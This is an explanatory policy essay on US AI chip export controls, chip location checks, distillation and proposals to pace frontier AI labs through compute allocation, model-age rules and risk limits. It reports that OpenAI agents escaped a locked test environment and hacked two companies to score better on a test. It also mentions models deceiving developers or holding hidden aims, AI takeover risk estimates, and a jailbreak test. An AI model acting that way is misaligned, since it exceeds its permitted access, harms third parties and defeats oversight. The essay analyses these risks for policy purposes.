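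In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the rules on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. It also added Chinese companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A month later, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and a new control on the weights (the internal numbers) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule.

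In January 2026 the government loosened the controls. Officials had previously reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial". The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips are too fast. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The seller may sell China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send China 500,000. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

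The bureau's latest rule, however, tightens controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule.

### Control at the factory, the data centre and the border

Controls on chipmaking equipment take the longest to work and may matter most, because one machine makes chips for years. ASML has never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese factories use older deep-ultraviolet machines, which must expose the finest layers several times. This is slower and spoils more chips. The older machines need spare parts and servicing, so a government can still restrict them after the sale.

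The United States makes few of these machines, but it claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would push allies to restrict more sales. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said Congress had softened the bill but that it would still bar the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

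A Chinese company could also design its own chip and pay TSMC to make it. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made part inside a Huawei AI processor, though Huawei was already on the Entity List. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless acceptable evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

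Until November, cloud access was the widest gap in the controls. Export law covered selling chips but not renting time on them, so a Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia on chips it was not allowed to own. Now anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will supply "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

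Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, at one site or across linked sites. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, but they could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about four months. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers, though the chips would be hard to combine into one training run.

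The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. Those systems can run on the same chips as frontier models, so the exemption depends on data-centre operators knowing what their customers are doing and reporting it honestly.

The oldest way around the controls is resale, in which a dealer buys chips legally in one country and ships them to another. The November rule therefore requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the seller reports the shipment. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, helped divert Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

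Enforcement also depends on diplomacy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule.

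### Can a chip prove where it is?

One answer to smuggling is to make the chip help prove its location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

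maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply five milliseconds later. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in empty space, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is probably within 500 kilometres and certainly within 750. It could be in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur but not in China, because even the southern island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

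Timing a chip's replies can show that it is close to the server but not that it is far away, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed one up. A slow reply might only mean a congested network, and a chip in a sealed-off building would not reply at all. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from a different machine in Malaysia. Even a perfect check would locate only the chip, so a chip that a company in Shanghai rents over the internet would still pass.

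The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some such safeguard, but not necessarily this one. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2025) also allowed on-site audits and certificates from American owners. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that it calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

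The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips, though he has nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

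The Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law on December 9, 2026. The day before, House leaders had included it in the final text of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and the House could vote within days. The same text includes the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would cost the government only about $12 million through 2031, which suggests that companies would do most of the checking themselves.

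Location checks also make the chips harder to sell. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had "backdoors", citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia said the chip had none.

### A wide gap in compute, a narrow one in models

China has far less AI compute than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. The data covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls, cites an estimate that the ratio would be about eleven to one if the United States closed the remaining gaps in its controls.

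The controls may not have caused all of this difference. Chinese spending on AI in 2025 was expected to be roughly a fifth to a quarter of American spending, so the difference in spending alone could produce a gap of four or five to one. Some of that spending shortfall is an effect of the controls, because Chinese companies can't buy the restricted chips. Chinese executives blame the controls for their shortage of compute. Anthropic quotes one unnamed executive as saying that the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China would be "huge, really huge".

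Chinese factories have not made up for the chips that export controls block. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia's production grew 2.5-fold, for example, Huawei's would rise by a quarter. But Huawei would fall further behind, partly because China has difficulty making high-bandwidth memory.

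Smuggling is harder to measure because those involved hide it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In one case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, those servers would contain about 62,500 chips. A single operator with all of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month and a half. Anthropic also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia.

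Despite this shortage, Chinese models are not far behind. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months", and Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that developers' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the capacity added worldwide, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as Ho and his colleagues estimated. Each year, a developer can then do about seven times as much:

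2.5 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 7.1

If a rival has the same algorithms but *r* times less compute, it falls behind by

lag in months = 12 × ln *r* ÷ ln 7.1

A fivefold shortage gives a lag of about ten months, and an elevenfold shortage gives about 15, which is within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure. The observed lag of seven months would correspond to only a threefold shortage. The calculation is crude, partly because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, but it suggests that Chinese developers either get more out of their domestic chips than one would expect from the totals or have help from elsewhere.

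### Copying a model instead of training one

Some of that help may come from distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and collects its answers and reasoning. The developer then discards the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. The student learns from worked solutions produced by a model that took far more compute to train.

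DeepSeek demonstrated the savings with its own models. In January 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and reported that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the extra training took

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain the model, more than 4,000 times as much as the distillation used. The distillation made the model much more capable while adding almost nothing to its total training compute.

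Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is ordinary engineering when developers use their own model or have the owner's permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and calls this a "distillation attack". Chip controls do not prevent it, because the answers are only text. A rival gets part of the benefit of a training run that an American company paid for, without importing a chip.

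Distillation requires a good starting model and enough chips to train it, so Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would hinder distillation too. The student model mostly acquires abilities that the teacher model already has, and it can't learn from a model that the owner keeps internal, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Preventing it is mainly up to the companies that sell access to the models, which would have to identify, among millions of paying customers, those collecting outputs to train their own models.

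### Does a lead make anyone safer?

*2028* describes two futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls, its models are one to two years ahead of China's, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the gaps remain, and China stays a few months behind, sells cheap AI around the world and uses AI for repression and cyberattacks. Anthropic also argues that a close race is less safe, because companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It believes China would negotiate more seriously about safety with a rival that was well ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the policy it recommends.

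The safety argument has some theoretical support from a model by Armstrong and his colleagues, in which a leader who knows that its lead is large takes more care. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also racing each other, so a 15-month lead over China would not give any of them 15 months to spare unless they or their government agreed to use the time for safety, which the controls do not require.

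A large lead might also make the side that is behind less careful. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites an American government test that used a common technique for evading safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic treats these figures as a reason to keep China behind. One would also expect such figures if developers short of chips and time cut safety work first, though the figures don't show that this is the cause.

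The essay in The Cairo Review argues that the controls have done more harm than good. By its account, they have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals, and made it harder to agree on safety rules, which cannot work globally without China. It cites DeepSeek and Huawei as evidence that the controls cannot hold China back. DeepSeek's V3 is weak evidence, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Huawei's output is small, which is evidence that the controls can hold China back, at least so far.

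The essay also says that China's leading AI developers are civilian, and that no company linked to the Chinese military would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. This is plausible, but it does not refute the case for the November rule, because a civilian company could train a model in Malaysia on harmless data and the army could then run the finished model in China. Anthropic says that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models.

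The two sides also disagree about whether the controls pushed China toward self-reliance. Anthropic points out that China was investing heavily in its own chips years before 2022. But a government plan doesn't guarantee customers, and Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them. The controls gave Huawei buyers it might not otherwise have won. Frequent rule changes add to this effect. Washington blocked the H20 and then allowed it, and it opened the way for H200 sales in the same year that Congress moved to ban Blackwell chips. A Chinese company that expects another reversal has good reason to buy some domestic chips even when better American ones are on sale. If China eventually makes competitive chips with its own machines, the United States will lose the leverage it now has from the concentrated supply chain.

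The Chinese government rejects the controls. It filed a complaint against them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and it accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold China back. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should pursue self-reliance in AI. When the three chip bills moved towards inclusion in the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Trump and Xi still discussed AI at their 2026 summits, but the controls have given China a grievance to raise in any negotiation.

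The controls have probably set Chinese developers back some months, and the November rule may set them back further. If the lag stays near seven months after Chinese companies lose their foreign data centres, overseas compute was not what kept them close. The controls have not stopped the competition. Chinese companies still release models close to the frontier, and American companies have sharply increased their spending since 2022.

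A state can use export controls to limit what a rival buys without the rival's consent and without slowing itself down, which is why these controls exist while other forms of compute governance remain proposals. For the same reason, they do little for safety. The January rule requires an independent laboratory to test the chips before they go to China, but nobody in either country has to test the models that developers train on those chips.

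## Can AI companies be slowed without being stopped?

American export controls target foreign developers. In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to prepare for slowing those companies too. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had more than 1,200 signatures the day after it appeared (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026).

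The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means moderating how fast the most capable AI advances, without necessarily stopping it.

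The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them was Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate developers as companies and now works at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training.

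The signers were a small minority of employees, but many of them run the research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* cites an early count of 546 signers from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (about 2%). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

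### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026. It also says the company expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier do the same and everyone can verify it. A pause by one company would only change which developer leads. A credible agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

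For now, Anthropic gives up nothing by making that offer, because nobody has built the verification system it depends on. Anthropic acknowledges that such systems took decades to build for other technologies and says it will help develop one for AI.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, while engineers secured its research systems. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company was using smaller runs to test its safeguards. Automated monitoring now uses additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The case shows that a company can slow down alone when it is worried about its own systems, but a delay of a few weeks is little evidence of whether it would accept falling behind for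 a year.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment (making AI behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until governments or auditors can enforce shared safety standards. Three days later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to supporting mandatory national rules and shared criteria for when development should slow or stop.

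On September 12, Amodei went beyond the July letter and called for an immediate slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. The firmest commitment reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) was to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic would let them see what its employees see, so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents, and Altman promised evaluators access too. Evaluators with that access could tell whether a company had slowed down, but the companies still had to decide how much slower to go.

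### Dividing up the chips

The most detailed answer is *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It was written in about a week after the letter and presents its ideas as tentative. It proposes rules on how American companies may use the compute they have.

Under one version, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. It could spend the remaining 5% on making its models more capable. If the customer minimum were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, because the company would have to idle any chip that wasn't serving customers. The group suggests such a pause as a stopgap while officials prepare something better.

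Auditors would work inside the company with roughly the same access as a privileged employee. For the 70% rule, they would check that the work a company describes as serving customers is for outside customers. They would also check that the company wasn't training models on its customers' data or on AI-generated data bought from others. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient.

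To enforce the 25% rule, auditors would mostly check that the company had published its results and code. The group chose publication because it doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capability research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that also benefited every competitor. The group would start the minimum at about 5% and raise it once the publication rules were working.

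The group also modelled the effects. It assumed that the rules begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It also assumed that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. Using two members' median estimates for the other inputs, the group found that the rules slow progress in the model, but mostly while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather gain the time later, when AI is more dangerous and could also do more useful safety research. These results depend heavily on how fast AI would improve itself without the rules, which nobody knows.

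### Why a percentage is not a ceiling

Take a company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents that used 500,000 of them for capability research before the rules. It may now use 50,000, a tenfold cut. But if its fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the capacity the world adds, its 5% grows at the same rate. It regains the old amount after

ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years.

| Years after the rule begins | Fleet | 5% for capability research | Combined minimum for other uses that would hold it at 50,000 |
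|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 2,500,000 | 125,000 | 98% |
| 2 | 6,250,000 | 312,500 | 99.2% |
| 2.5 | about 9,900,000 | about 494,000 | 99.5% |

A fixed percentage therefore slows growth but sets no lasting ceiling. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the most capable models regularly, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums. The last column of the table shows how quickly the minimums would have to rise to keep the number of research chips constant. A minimum of 99.5% would leave only 0.5% of a company's compute for research, so an accounting error of half a percentage point could double it.

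Better algorithms would shorten the delay. If they kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the company would regain its old effective research compute in about 14 months. But the rule would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the actual delay should be between 14 months and two and a half years.

With 50,000 chips, the company could still train large models. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, in 58 days. But the company would have far less compute for the experiments that show how to build better models.

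A limit on the number of research chips would cap hardware, but it would be harder to agree on because someone would have to choose the number. The limit would still need to be lowered as algorithms improved.

### What companies would still compete on

Companies under these rules would still compete for customers by offering cheaper, faster service and better products. They would also compete to hire researchers who could do the most with a small allocation of chips.

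Companies would also have a reason to keep building data centres. For each chip it added for capability research, a company would have to add 14 to serve customers and five for published safety work. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier for servers, those 20 chips would cost $800,000, though a company with plenty of customers would earn much of it back. The rule could therefore slow the race to improve models while increasing competition to build capacity, and a foreign government that judged American intentions by spending would see no restraint.

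This feature also makes the rule easier to finance than a halt, because chips that serve customers bring in money to pay lenders and landlords.

The change would still be drastic for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute, about 27% of it to serve customers. Under the proposed split, about $6.2 billion would have gone to serving customers, $2.2 billion to published safety research and $445 million to capability research. Anthropic would have had to sell about 2.6 times as much computing, probably at lower prices, or leave chips idle.

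### Limiting which models do the research

The AI Futures Project's main alternative to allocation minimums would let companies use an AI model for research and development only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still divide their compute as they chose. The group recommends adopting either this rule or the minimums.

The effect grows with the speed of progress. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest one can. If the newest could do 16 hours of skilled work, the permitted model could do a little over three. If the doubling time fell to one month, the newest model could handle tasks 512 times as long. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should object less to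 the rule, since by their forecasts it would hold companies back only a little.

The rule would also reverse the usual order of access to new models. Customers could use a model for months before the company could let it work on its successor, so outsiders would have time to find its faults. A model with hidden aims could not influence its successor's training until then.

Auditors would need to read records of what the models do and decide which tasks count as AI research. Some cases would be easy, but engineers use the same coding agents for billing software and training software, and one piece of code may serve both. The group thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction with practice. It would like exceptions for safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exceptions if companies abused them.

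### Limiting risk directly

If regulators had time to prepare it, the group would prefer a rule that limits the danger itself. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations in the coming period would cause an irreversible disaster. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a limit. A company could choose how to reduce the danger, for instance by withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its developers, or by using a slower design whose reasoning people can read.

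The example limit is about 1% a month. It assumes that at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies at 1% a month for 18 months produce a combined risk of

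1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

If regulation stretched the same period to 30 months and the limit stayed at 1%, the total could reach 60%. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as development slows. Otherwise, the added months could cancel out the safety gained by slowing down.

The authors admit that a 1% risk is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. They also admit that the takeover figures are only examples and that companies would press assessors for low estimates. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. An official who let a company exceed a fixed compute limit would be easier to catch.

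### Waiting for a danger sign

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. It would impose no minimums in advance, but if a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, developing applications or making further automation safer. IFP says AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

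Both plans would move resources to customers and safety research, but they differ over when to start and how strictly to require it. The AI Futures Project wants trials straight away, including a minimum of 5 to 20% for safety, so that auditors have experience before they need it. IFP gives more weight to the harm a slowdown would do if the danger never arrived.

IFP finds mixed evidence about timing. In one simple forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress has sped up with its latest models, but as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests had not detected a recent acceleration. A conditional rule suits this disagreement because people who expect no acceleration can accept a limit they think will never apply.

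Officials would have difficulty noticing a dangerous trend in time because automated research takes place inside companies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents already produce more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers work. If officials needed nine months to detect the trend, agree on a response and carry it out, the length of tasks AI could handle might grow nearly fivefold in the meantime. They would have to set the threshold well below the level they feared, which would reintroduce some of the drawbacks that IFP wants to avoid. IFP's first recommendation is therefore that companies publish more about how far they have automated their research.

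### Making compute more expensive

Governments could also slow companies by taxing chips or computing, but it is not obvious that this would make AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI: Compute Pricing and the Safety Tax* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models competing developers who divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. In this model, more expensive computing leaves developers with less of both.

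They found that in a race between identical developers, a higher price for compute improves safety only if performance scales faster with spending than safety does. As a simplified example, suppose a developer's odds of avoiding disaster equal its safety output divided by its performance, and start at four to one, an 80% chance. If the price of compute then doubles and the developer keeps the same budget and the same split between safety and performance, it buys half as much compute for each.

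If performance rises with the square of compute and safety rises in direct proportion to it, halving compute cuts performance to a quarter and safety to a half. The odds improve to eight to one, or 89%. If instead safety rises with the square of compute and performance rises in direct proportion, safety falls to a quarter and performance to a half, and the odds worsen to two to one, or 67%.

Nobody has measured the effects of extra compute spending on alignment and general intelligence well enough to choose a tax. Pachocki worries that alignment may not advance sufficiently faster than general intelligence, but he doesn't estimate how extra spending would affect either. OpenAI's monitoring needs more compute as its models do more work, so a tax on compute would make that safeguard more expensive too.

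In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, but subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often reduces safety.

An allocation rule avoids some of this uncertainty because it limits capability research while requiring safety research. A general tax makes both more expensive, along with customers' ordinary use of AI.

### Relabelled research and customer data

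A company short of research chips would be tempted to mislabel its capability research. Publication weakens that temptation, but much honest safety work also improves models. Pachocki gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that was key to training the first AI assistants. Publishing such a discovery would help every developer.

The more safety work spills over into capability research in this way, the faster the company recovers. If published safety work is equivalent to another 5% of compute for capability research, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the example company effectively has 100,000 research chips and returns to its old 500,000 in about 21 months. If it is equivalent to 15%, the company effectively has 200,000 and returns to 500,000 in one year.

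Stricter publication rules would not solve this and could make the research less useful, because a company that had to publish everything might keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments. The group would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, but auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability gains are published. It also describes a rule that doesn't require publication. Auditors would instead judge whether the work was really safety research and estimate how much it improved the company's models.

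The 70% reserved for customers is a larger loophole, because a model's successful answers can be used as training material. Suppose a friendly customer rents 100,000 chips to produce such answers, then sells the answers to the developer. The chips count as serving customers, but the developer has effectively added them to its official allowance of 50,000 research chips. The ban on buying AI-generated data is meant to stop this, but to enforce it, auditors would have to trace payments, shared owners and data passed through other firms.

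If companies were banned from training on customer data, their engineers would still learn from customers by reading complaints and seeing which products sell. This gap seems acceptable because companies would gain ideas but not the compute to test them.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Companies might agree to some of this without waiting for Congress. If they trusted the same auditors, each could slow down a little, check that the others had followed, and then slow down further. The AI Futures Project compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can grow in small steps. The arrangement would be fragile because a single defector could send everyone back to racing.

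American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to try to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn competitors' agreements to restrict output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into that category. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from engineers who argued that competitive bidding endangered the public.

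The legal risk depends on how the agreement is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one design in *Coordinated Pausing*. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model, and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop. A contract among the companies to stop carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The promises, notices and penalties that would make a pause dependable would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

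Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accused the companies of an illegal agreement to slow down, which they say would give paying customers less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down independently, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their main evidence is that the companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the same day. The claim may fail, but it shows that even public statements of support can get a company sued.

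Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers who led the drafting of three AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing, which the plaintiffs call illegal.

A federal law would largely remove the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Antitrust agencies could also publish guidance on safety agreements, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. This is a strong argument for governing compute allocation through a legal requirement rather than a voluntary pact. Until Congress acts, the safest option for a company is to slow down for its own reasons and explain them publicly, as OpenAI did in August.

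### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Many critics think safety rules would benefit the companies proposing them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the plan to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps generic medicines off the market. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for safety rules that would not shield leading companies from competition.

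This complaint would have some merit under percentage rules. If one company has 4,000,000 H100-equivalents and another has 400,000, the 5% allowance gives them 200,000 and 20,000 research chips. The larger company can perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, while the smaller needs almost five months and can do nothing else with its allowance in that time. Before the rule, the smaller company could have caught up by devoting nearly all its chips to one ambitious project. A new developer with no customers could meet the 70% minimum only by leaving chips idle.

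Lehane says that frontier rules should cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, not start-ups. An allowance could do this more smoothly than a list of companies. If every developer could use its first 50,000 chips freely and the percentages applied only to the rest, the company with 400,000 chips would have 67,500 for research and the one with 4,000,000 would have 247,500. The ratio of their research chips would fall from ten to one to less than four to one. However, the allowance would increase total capability research, and large companies might split themselves up to claim several allowances, so the law would have to count affiliates together.

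Rules that depend on risk estimates could favour large companies in another way, because those companies can afford more safety staff and can make better arguments. The nine-month rule treats companies of different sizes more evenly, since the date a model finished training doesn't depend on the size of the company's fleet. The rule would still hurt a challenger that had no older model of its own, unless it could use someone else's.

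### What if China does not slow down?

Slowing only American companies could quickly reverse their advantage in research compute. Suppose a Chinese developer has 200,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth as many as the American company in the example, and uses half of them for capability research. The rule would cut the American company's research chips from 500,000 to 50,000, half as many as the Chinese developer uses.

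The American company would still have better models at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. The group concludes that domestic rules could gain at most about a year, and that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

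Better security could make that year more valuable. If Chinese spies can steal a new model soon after an American company builds it, building it first gives the United States little lasting advantage. Companies could use a slower period to protect their models better. But the 70% minimum would also weaken the American lead by making American models cheaper and more widely available to developers who want to train their own models on the answers.

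China might follow the American example, as the AI Futures Project hopes, or it might suspect the motives behind it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai assesses Anthropic's pause proposal in light of the company's commercial interests as well as its technical concerns.

A company can quickly move chips from customers back to research, so American officials could respond if China did not follow. Foreign officials would worry about how quickly the company could do this. After two and a half years of growth, the example company would own about 9.9 million H100-equivalents. If the government then lifted the rule and the company returned to using half of them for capability research, it would have nearly five million H100-equivalents for research, ten times as many as when the slowdown began.

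## What happened when states limited arms or arms budgets?

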